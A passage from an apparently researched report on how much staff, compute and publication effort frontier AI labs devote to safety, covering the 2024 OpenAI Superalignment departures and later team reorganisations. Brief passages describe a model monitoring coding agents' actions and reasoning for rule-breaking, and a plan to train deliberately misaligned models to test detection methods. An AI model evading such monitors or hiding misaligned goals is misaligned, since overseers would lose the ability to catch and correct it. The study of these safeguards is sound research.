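| Anthropic | 5,300 | 40 | 0.8% | 119 | 2.2% |
| Four labs together | 11,000 | 85 | 0.8% | 373 | 3.4% |

(The narrow count for the four labs includes nobody from xAI, because the survey did not list it. The total of 11,000 is from March 2026, before Anthropic reached 5,300.)

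The table probably understates Anthropic's share of safety staff, which appears as half of OpenAI's under the broad definition. The Anthropic row divides a March safety count by a September workforce, and the company was growing quickly. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 8,500 of the four labs' 11,000 employees in March, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 2,500. Anthropic's 119 safety staff would then have been roughly 5 per cent of the two labs' combined workforce, and a larger share of Anthropic's own.

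So we cannot rank the two companies from these figures. Anthropic may have hired more safety staff between March and September, and Glass.ai's search of public profiles may have missed some who were already there. Kolter's figure is better sourced, since he had access to OpenAI's own information.

The share of staff working on safety can also fall while the safety team grows. If OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees and still has 200 safety staff, the share will drop from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent. It would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share unchanged. If the team grew by half, to 300, the share would still fall to about 3.8 per cent.

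Comparing safety researchers with other researchers avoids some of this problem, because hiring more salespeople does not change the result. In the 2022 breakdown, OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers made up 21 per cent of the 145 people in the three research groups. The same 30 people would be about 7.5 per cent of the roughly 400 employees that Aschenbrenner reported in March 2023. Either share could be useful, but comparing a 21 per cent share of researchers in 2022 with a 4.4 per cent share of all staff in 2026 would greatly exaggerate any decline.

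Even if the broad count is wrong, safety staff are probably a small share of employees. If Glass.ai missed half of them, the real number would be 746, or just under 7 per cent of the four labs' employees. Safety teams would have to be about 15 times as large as Glass.ai estimated to make up half of the workforce. The labs' claim that safety is part of everybody's job is harder to test, since it implies that much of the work happens outside any safety team.

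### Safety research as a share of publications

One advantage of counting publications is that anyone can repeat the count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted items as safety research if they were more likely than not to be about safety, then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share changed over time.

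Anthropic's share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company is mostly a legacy of 2023, and that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

The evidence for this ranking is weak. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post changes the safety share in an average year by 17 percentage points. The companies' 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. A model given only titles can also misclassify posts, and the method gives a short announcement the same weight as a project that took a large team a year.

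A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. This omission would make Anthropic's measured safety share too low, and could make it appear to decline if the company moved more of its safety posts to that site over time. Finke accepted the criticism and said a second version would probably be needed.

Another reader raised the more basic problem that labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. Suppose a lab completes 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities, and publishes eight of each. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If it later publishes 24 capabilities projects instead of eight, the safety share of its publications falls to 25 per cent even though its research has not changed.

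Similarly, Finke suggests that the share of safety research at Anthropic may have stayed the same while the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, began to publish more. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which may make safety look like a smaller part of its AI research than it is.

Finke replied that successful capabilities research would surely become public after about six months. The reader disagreed, saying that frontier labs seldom make such work public at all, although many still publish commercially useful safety research. If the reader is right, safety probably makes up a smaller share of the labs' work on language models than of their publications on them.

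A lab's publications are useful evidence of how much it contributes to safety as a public good, but the number and quality of its published safety findings matter more than their share of everything it publishes. A lab that publishes 20 useful safety papers among 200 adds more to shared knowledge than one that publishes five among ten.

People also disagree about which safety research is useful. One reader of Finke's post argued that none of it could prevent AI from killing everyone, and that the world would be slightly safer if the labs had no safety teams because campaigners could more easily get the labs shut down. On this view, the number of people doing useful safety work at the labs is zero. Few would go that far, though Aschenbrenner had milder doubts of the same kind.

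### Whom the labs are trying to hire

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) looked at open jobs at the leading labs in early March 2026. Research of every kind made up 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related jobs had risen from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

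At OpenAI, 17 per cent of job openings were for people who help customers adopt its products, more than twice the share for research. Twenty-one openings, about 3 per cent of the total, were connected with designing its own chips, which implies roughly 700 openings altogether. On that estimate, about 50 were in research and about 200 in sales.

Denain and Hutcheson did not separate safety research from other research. If a third of OpenAI's research openings were in safety, safety research would account for a little over 2 per cent of all openings. But some safety jobs probably fall into other categories. An engineer who builds guardrails may appear under engineering, and an investigator under security or legal work.

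Job postings also reflect the staff a company wants rather than the staff it has. Denain and Hutcheson note that one advertisement for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. A lab that had just lost half of its safety staff might have more safety openings than one that had already filled its safety teams.

The postings suggest that sales will take up more of the labs' workforce, which would reduce the safety share even if no safety researcher left. But rapid growth in sales staff may also bring in revenue that pays for more safety work, particularly the kinds that customers want.

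### Computing power and money

Safety research also needs computing power, and a large team without enough of it may achieve little. The best-known figure comes from 2023, when OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. The pledge doesn't show how much the company had used for safety until then. The 5 per cent set aside for safety in Gan's model is an assumption.

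Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic cost $1 million a year, a deliberately high figure, they would cost about $60 million over the same six months. That is less than 1 per cent of the computing and infrastructure spending, which would be about $90 million.

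Moving one per cent of computing power to or from safety could therefore affect the budget more than doubling or dismissing the safety team, but a headcount would not show the change.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty does not set a minimum budget for safety. Companies also have reasons to describe their spending differently to investors, who may dislike costs that bring in no revenue, than to the public, who may welcome them. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety.

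OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, had initially committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". AI resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. We cannot tell from these totals how much will pay for safety research, because the commitment also covers curing diseases.

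AI can also do some safety work. OpenAI told the institute that one of its most capable models monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. The model reviews everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may break company rules or go against what the user wanted. This monitoring uses a lot of computing power but may need few people.

Headcounts will become less informative as AI does more of the work. Anthropic said in its prospectus that its Claude models wrote 90 per cent of contributions to its code in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If safety researchers became equally productive, a team of 40 could do far more than two years earlier. But capabilities researchers have the same tools, so the balance between safety and capabilities work would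 not necessarily improve. It would get worse if AI were better at making models more capable than at finding out whether they are safe.

### What a low share can show

Even by the broad counts, more than 95 per cent of staff at these labs appear to work outside safety. The counts also support Aschenbrenner's complaint that outsiders overestimate how many people are working on the problem. Frontier labs probably don't have thousands of researchers studying how to control advanced AI, since that would be many times more than anyone has found.

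A low share of employees working on safety does not by itself show that safety is undersupplied. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees has 100 safety researchers, while one with 100 employees has 20. Safety researchers make up 2 per cent of the larger company and 20 per cent of the smaller one, but the larger company may produce five times as much safety research. In the four-lab example, everyone's benefit depended on the total amount of safety work, not on its share of each lab's activities.

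Whether safety is undersupplied depends on how much another researcher would reduce the risk. In the earlier example of a company that might cause $50 trillion of damage, society's expected loss was $500 billion and the company's was $5 billion. If a researcher costs $1 million, society gains if the company hires one who reduces the chance of disaster by more than one part in 500,000. The company gains only if the reduction is more than one part in 5,000.

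A researcher who would reduce the risk by one part in 50,000 is therefore worth $10 million to society but only $100,000 to the company. If the company could hire many such researchers but doesn't, it is supplying too little safety, whether 1 per cent or 30 per cent of its staff work on safety. To find out whether this is happening, we would need to know what additional researchers could achieve, which none of the headcounts measures.

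Jones's estimates of what society should be willing to pay allow a rough comparison. If the 373 people that Glass.ai found cost $1 million each a year, the total would be $373 million, about one eight-hundredth of the $300 billion that makes up 1 per cent of US GDP. A gap this large makes undersupply more plausible. However, the $373 million leaves out computing power and everyone who works on safety outside the four labs, and Jones's figures assume that extra spending would reduce the risk.

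Olson notes that about a dozen people did most of the Google DeepMind work on protein folding that led to a Nobel Prize, and uses this as evidence that companies give little staff time to their most admired projects. The example also shows that a project can succeed with well under 1 per cent of a company's staff. But researchers could check predicted protein shapes against ones that laboratories had already measured. Nobody can yet check a method for controlling a superhuman AI in that way, so safety research may need more people working on different approaches.

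A headcount also doesn't measure how willing a lab is to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay could reduce risk without adding anyone to the safety team. A lab could also double its safety staff while cutting the time it allows for testing.

Averages across labs can also hide a weak safety team at one lab. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, 100 extra safety staff at the most careful lab may protect people less than ten at the least careful one. The available counts include no separate figure for xAI, and the only figure for Meta is a guess of five people.

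A small safety team may reflect a shortage of suitable people, as Aschenbrenner thought it did at OpenAI, so we can't infer free riding from its size. A lab with 15 safety researchers and 15 funded vacancies is in a different position from one that has just cut its team from 30 to 15.

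## The 2024 departures from OpenAI's safety teams

In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI. A former colleague estimated that about half of the company's staff working on those risks had left by August. They gave different reasons for leaving. OpenAI said it had moved the work to other teams.

### Ten months of Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods such as RLHF would not be enough to control such AI.

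They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. This involved three steps:

1. Train the AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to judge them.
2. Search automatically for harmful behaviour in the trained model and for signs of trouble in its inner workings.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the team's methods catch them.

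OpenAI planned to share the results widely and described making other companies' models safer as an important part of the work. This kind of safety research comes closest to a public good.

On 17 November 2023, four months after the Superalignment team was formed, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Employees rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024 but no longer directed Superalignment, according to people who spoke to Jeremy Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

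Both leaders resigned on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Fortune (2024) noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2023 estimates of the number of alignment researchers appear above, had left before them. He had joined Superalignment after making those estimates, and OpenAI had reportedly fired him. Leike explained his resignation that Friday. The same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that Superalignment would no longer exist as a separate team. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other jobs in the company.

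The second team, AGI Readiness, studied how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for increasingly capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI would move the team's members to other teams.

### What the 20 per cent pledge meant

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge did not include a share of any computing power bought later. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips at the time and later bought 900,000 more, the pledge would cover at most 20,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the total.

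Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. One of them said nobody had defined how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the final year. By the sources' account, the team received too little to meet the first interpretation. They didn't say how much it received, so it is unclear whether the amount met either of the others.

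OpenAI's pledge also covered work on the problem by any of its teams. The company called Superalignment its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so it could have kept the pledge after May 2024. No public figures show whether it did.

OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between. Senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests for more, according to Kahn's sources, even though the team was far below the 20 per cent OpenAI had pledged. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back more ambitious ideas.

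Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their company shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

### From about 30 people to about 16

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, estimated that half of the AGI safety staff had left. He said about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, August 2024). That is a drop of about 47 per cent.

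Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike and two co-founders, Sutskever and John Schulman. Kokotajlo himself would be the eleventh, so his estimate does not rest on his memory alone. But he had left four months before he gave it, and he did not say whether OpenAI had hired replacements.

Kokotajlo's count covers people working on the dangers of future systems, not those who keep current models safe, so it can't be compared with Kolter's figure of about 200, which covers all of OpenAI's safety groups. It is also hard to reconcile with the 25 people who remained on Superalignment in May. Together with their two leaders, they would make up 27 of the 30 people he counted, leaving only three for everyone else who worked on AGI safety, such as governance researchers, so he probably used a narrower definition of that work.

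Even so, this was more than ordinary turnover. If a quarter of the staff normally left each year, a group of 30 would lose about five people in eight months, not 14.

### What the people who left said

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He wanted it to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and effects on society. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the previous years and that his team had struggled to get computing power over the previous few months. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked events as they happened, quotes his posts at length.

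Kokotajlo's complaints were more about influence and trust. He told Goldman that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about the risks. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than acting together. He suspected others shared his concerns, but said he couldn't speak for all of them.

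Brundage gave a milder account in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, writing that he wanted time for other research, more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry. He also felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that he had accused the company of placing increasingly restrictive limits on his research. He put it more softly himself, writing that some limits were reasonable and that he had helped write OpenAI's policies, but that the limits had become too much for him. He still recommended working there in many or most cases, and was pleased that the company was investing more in safety culture.

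Rosie Campbell worked on Brundage's team and left soon after him. On 7 May 2026 she testified in the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered members of the dissolved teams other jobs, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. She thought it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that work. About half of her team left the company rather than take another job there, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*.

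Musk, who owns the OpenAI competitor xAI, called Campbell as a witness. But she testified under oath, OpenAI's lawyers could question her, and some of her testimony did not help Musk. For example, she said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. She and other former employees also filed a brief in the case in 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, who appears in Goldman's list of departures, told Fortune (2025) that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

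The trial of Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI did not settle why safety staff left. The judge told lawyers that the case was not about the safety risks of AI, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

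We should not read much into the silence or politeness of people who left early in 2024. OpenAI's exit agreements barred them from criticising the company, and they risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign or broke the terms. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that the company would change it.

Sutskever's public farewell shows how misleading such statements can be. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns* (2024) that he was "confident" OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Two years later, he told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying".

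### Chips for products or for research

Leike and Campbell both thought that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Campbell recalled that people at the company had often talked about AGI and safety, but said it became "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed. That shift would explain why managers refused the team's requests for computing power and why she could not find a similar job.

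Safety research could lose computing power even if nobody at OpenAI came to care less about safety. Suppose a batch of chips can either serve customers, which would earn the company $30 million, or run safety experiments worth $20 million to OpenAI and $200 million to the world. OpenAI gains more by serving customers, although the experiments are worth far more to the world. If weaker demand for ChatGPT reduced the revenue from those chips to $10 million, the company would choose the experiments. A more successful product therefore increases the revenue OpenAI gives up when it uses chips for safety research.

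Altman testified that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Commercial growth can give safety researchers more chips even if their share of the supply shrinks, but only if the company lets them use the extra chips, and Superalignment's leaders could not get the amount they wanted. When OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell about the need for computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

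Commercial pressure alone doesn't explain OpenAI's decisions, because the company launched Superalignment and promised it substantial resources in July 2023, when ChatGPT was already a success. One reader of the forum post thought the team was "safety-washing", a way to make the company look responsible. Another replied that a company interested only in its image would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying rather than on obscure governance research. He thought some leaders sincerely wanted the team, while others tolerated it or liked the publicity.

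We also don't know how often OpenAI refused requests from other research teams. If it turned down most requests from every team, Superalignment was one of many that didn't get what they asked for. If it usually approved requests from teams working on new models, the case that safety lost out would be much stronger. Leike's complaint about priorities suggests the latter, but he gave no figures on other teams' requests.

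### Where the work went

OpenAI said it had integrated Superalignment's work more deeply into its other research, a change that began weeks before the team's leaders left, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Companies that spread out their safety staff argue that safety should be part of all their work. Critics reply that a separate team is better at securing resources and being heard in company decisions.

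Several facts support OpenAI's account. The company reassigned the 25 people instead of dismissing them. Kokotajlo, who had reason to be critical, said that some of them could still work on similar projects. When AGI Readiness closed, its economists moved together under OpenAI's new chief economist, and Brundage was arranging to pass some projects to a new Mission Alignment team.

But a reorganisation in May cannot explain why the team was short of computing power before then, or why so many people left. The new arrangements also didn't last. Schulman, whom the first reports in May named as the new leader of the alignment work, had left by August. Collin Burns, who was lead author on the December 2023 paper, had also left. According to Campbell's testimony, a company can find new jobs for everyone on a team without continuing all of the team's work.

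The type of safety work also seems to have changed. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised rigorous testing, strong security and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development, and less on theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe. Testing the next product is largely product safety, so OpenAI could have spent as much on safety as before, or more, while producing less of the long-term research that markets undersupply.

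Altman and Brockman might still have been right about how to make progress. If researchers learn more from real models than from theory, as the founders of Mechanize believe, the change could have produced more useful knowledge. But Superalignment had also planned experiments on real models, so its closure was not simply a move from theory to practice.

### The fight over Altman

Five of Kahn's sources said Superalignment found it harder to get computing power after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Sutskever, the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its share, was no longer there to argue for it. The directors who left with him had focused on AGI safety, and Campbell testified that their replacements lacked similar experience. People who had backed the losing side, or depended on someone who had, might well expect less support afterward.

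The timing fits this explanation better than it fits a gradual turn towards products. But one source told Kahn that the team had struggled from the beginning to get computing power, before Sutskever publicly fell out with Altman. Kokotajlo's concerns also began before November 2023, and Leike described a problem that went back years.

The dispute was also more than a conflict between a safety faction and a commercial one. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, testified that there was no single cause, and that the reasons were concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had been thinking about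 removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. Sutskever must have had doubts about Altman well before Superalignment launched, so the breakdown in their relationship can't have begun with the team's shortage of chips.

The argument about Altman's honesty did involve safety. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). If OpenAI's directors couldn't trust what Altman told them, they would have found it hard to check whether the company was being careful.

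But some people who cared about safety supported Altman's return. Campbell signed the staff letter asking for it because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be less committed to safety. Sutskever also signed, to save the company.

A lost power struggle can explain who had the authority to cut the work, but not why they would want to. The winners might have wanted to punish opponents, pursue safety in a different way, or use the chips for products. Only the wish to use the chips for products fits the commercial pressure that the undersupply argument predicts.

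### The same work somewhere else

Some people left OpenAI to do similar work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning and continued his research on controlling systems smarter than people. Schulman joined Anthropic in August, writing that he wanted to focus on alignment and do more hands-on research, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Sutskever set up a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence, and Brundage planned to start or join a non-profit.

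If ten of the 14 people who left went on doing the same research, OpenAI lost almost half of its long-term safety staff, but the world lost only four safety researchers. Those ten might have achieved more elsewhere if their new employers gave them more computing power or let them publish more freely. People also move to OpenAI from other labs. It has since hired a head of preparedness from Anthropic, according to NeuronFeed.

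Schulman's and Brundage's explanations are the best evidence that some departures had little to do with a loss of support for safety. They don't account for Leike's departure, since he might have stayed if OpenAI had given his team what he asked for. A researcher who moves to a rival for more computing power is both drawn by what the rival offers and reacting to what the old lab lacked. Kokotajlo's phrase about people giving up also suggests that some of them weren't simply choosing between two good jobs.

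Moving a researcher from one lab to another can change how safe everyone is, even if the research continues. Under the summation rule, which lab does the work doesn't matter as long as it shares the results. Under the weakest-link rule, OpenAI's rivals cannot make up for less care at OpenAI. A new lab can also add another competitor to the race, which raises the risk in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

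Kokotajlo's estimate is not enough to calculate how much safety work the world lost. That would also require knowing where each person went, what they work on now, and whether OpenAI replaced them. The departures do show that safety staff can leave when a lab won't give them enough computing power or influence, which a competitor may offer.

### Did OpenAI expect somebody else to do it?

OpenAI could have free ridden on others' safety research, but that isn't evidence that it did. Anthropic was doing similar research and soon employed some of the people who had left OpenAI.

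The known statements of OpenAI's leaders suggest that they weren't relying on rivals to do the safety work. They announced Superalignment as work that other companies could use, and after Leike resigned Altman agreed that "we have a lot more to do". Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he didn't think the company's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about their views, they had little reason to think their rivals were handling the problem adequately.

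They could have hidden other motives in their public statements, since admitting to free riding would make a company look bad. Internal messages would be better evidence. The trial made public some of OpenAI's emails, texts and private notes, but press accounts of testimony from Campbell, Sutskever, Toner and Murati mention no executive who wanted to leave safety research to another lab.

Free riding would also be a plausible explanation if there were evidence of crowding out, such as OpenAI cutting Superalignment's computing power just after Anthropic expanded its own research and restoring it when Anthropic cut back. Kahn's sources instead linked the worsening shortage of computing power to a struggle inside OpenAI.

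The people who left described something closer to a race than to free riding. Kokotajlo said that each company unsurprisingly concludes it would be good for humanity if it won, because its staff have an incentive to believe so. In court, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk, said that the first company to build AGI would have a very big advantage. Brundage wrote that companies cut corners because they assume their rivals will and cannot check whether they have. Cutting corners for that reason is not free riding. Brundage made clear that he was not commenting on OpenAI in particular.

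OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, is harder to interpret. A lab that neglected safety only because it feared falling behind its rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote that the company's objections did "not seem in good faith". But a company can support common rules and still dislike a particular bill, and one that opposes every rule might want to beat its rivals rather than free ride on their safety work.

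Free riding could also have happened inside OpenAI after the team closed. Members of a team dedicated to studying how to control future AI know that nobody else will do it. When that work is spread across a company with products to release, each group can put its own deadlines first and assume that another group is working on the problem, as in the volunteer's dilemma. None of the people who left described this happening.

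## Cuts and reorganisations of safety teams at other companies and since 2024

Microsoft and Meta closed safety teams in 2023, and OpenAI kept reorganising its own after the 2024 departures. Dismissing safety staff reduces the number of people working on safety, but moving them to other safety jobs does not, although press reports tend to treat both as cuts.

| Date | Change | What happened to the staff | The company's answer |
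|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft closed its ethics and society team | About seven people lost their jobs | It had added people working on responsible AI elsewhere |
| November 2023 | Meta split up its Responsible AI team | Most moved to generative AI products | It would keep investing in safe AI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's head of Preparedness stepped down | He moved to a healthcare team | Several teams now shared the work |
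| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team | All seven moved to other teams | It confirmed the transfers |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged safety with research | The head of safety systems left | Demands on safety were rising as models came out faster |
| July 2026, reported in August | OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team | Nobody appears to have lost a job | It denied dissolving the team |
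| October 2026 | OpenAI fired three safety researchers | All three lost their jobs | They had broken rules on sensitive information |

Across these seven changes, companies dismissed about ten people, seven at Microsoft and three at OpenAI. Transfers probably affected more people, and it is much harder to find out whether those people kept doing safety work.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and Microsoft dismissed them in March 2023 while cutting 10,000 jobs across the company. The newsletter Platformer reported that an executive had told the team in 2022 that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

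Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. It said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams, so its total may have grown even though it closed this team. Still, the closure is some evidence against the view that customers pay for safety, because the team's work was close to product safety and Microsoft cut the team just as the race to release chatbots began.

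Meta's decision fits that view better. It split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products, where their work could make those products more acceptable to users. A larger cut in October 2025 removed about 600 jobs across research, products and infrastructure in Meta's AI division, so it was not aimed at safety in particular.

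### A team that explained the mission

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the mission alignment team's seven members to other teams. Sam Altman had announced in September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead the team, so it lasted about 16 months. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI, and left the company within months.

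It is debatable whether the mission alignment team was a safety team. The headline of TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, linked it with "safe" and "trustworthy" AI. But the report, as quoted by the website Ftrain, described the team as designed to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. OpenAI's separate alignment team, which does technical research, continued.

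The closure of mission alignment may have mattered more for projects that had come from other teams. When OpenAI closed AGI Readiness in October 2024, Miles Brundage was arranging to pass some of its work to mission alignment, so any project that made that move needed a third team 16 months later. If three-quarters of projects survived each move, only 56 per cent would be left after two, even if nobody lost a job.

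### Two descriptions of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 17 August 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut the team at the end of July and divided its subjects among senior staff in other teams, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk.

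OpenAI denied the report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI's ability to improve itself, all of whom reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether several specialists who report to the same manager are still a team.

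OpenAI had described a similar arrangement more than a year earlier. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, had left the post to become what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A company spokesperson said then that several teams were sharing the preparedness work. Yet in May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, told a court about a preparedness team. The name can evidently stay in use when the work is spread across teams, so its use in August 2026 is weak evidence that a single team still does the work.

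It matters more whether somebody has the time and authority to combine the separate findings. Suppose the biology specialists find that a model can design a dangerous organism but can't obtain the materials, while the cyber specialists find that it can break into a supplier's ordering system. Each group might call the danger in its own subject moderate, but anyone who saw both results would rate the overall danger much higher.

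Jain could do this, or the Safety Advisory Group could, the internal committee to which OpenAI moved all its safety governance in 2025. But the people in these posts keep changing. Preparedness lost two heads in less than a year, Candela and his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI reassigned in July 2024. The Safety Advisory Group rotates its leadership every year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired it in April 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026. Rotation brings fresh views, as the company's spokesperson argued, but a new chair has to learn what the last one knew.

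### Close to the work or independent of it

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety organisation into research, which raised the same issue on a larger scale. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Jain replaced him, at first as interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

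In a memo seen by WIRED, Chen said the company made the change because it was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". A safety researcher who works with the people training a model can object to a design before they have spent months on it, whereas a separate team may first see the model when it is nearly finished, when changes are harder to make and people are waiting for the release. A separate three-week review takes up about 12 per cent of a six-month release cycle but half of a six-week one.

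OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the later changes to Preparedness in similar terms, promising "more robust" safeguards and closer ties between research, safety, security and model development (CTech, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

The drawback is that the safety teams are less independent. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter commentary, aidatumpoint noted that they answer to Glaese, who answers to Chen. If both are judged on how good OpenAI's models are and how soon they come out, they have a reason to settle doubtful cases in favour of release, even if they are careful. Safety staff can still turn to Kolter's board committee, which has no release schedule to keep, but going over a manager's head is harder than reporting to somebody independent.

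Independence also determines how much a second check helps. Suppose a safety researcher on a product team and a separate review team each miss one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault only one time in 100. If the same deadline makes both skip the same tests, they miss the same faults, so one in ten still gets through and the second check adds nothing. A company could therefore lose most of the benefit of a second check without dismissing anyone.

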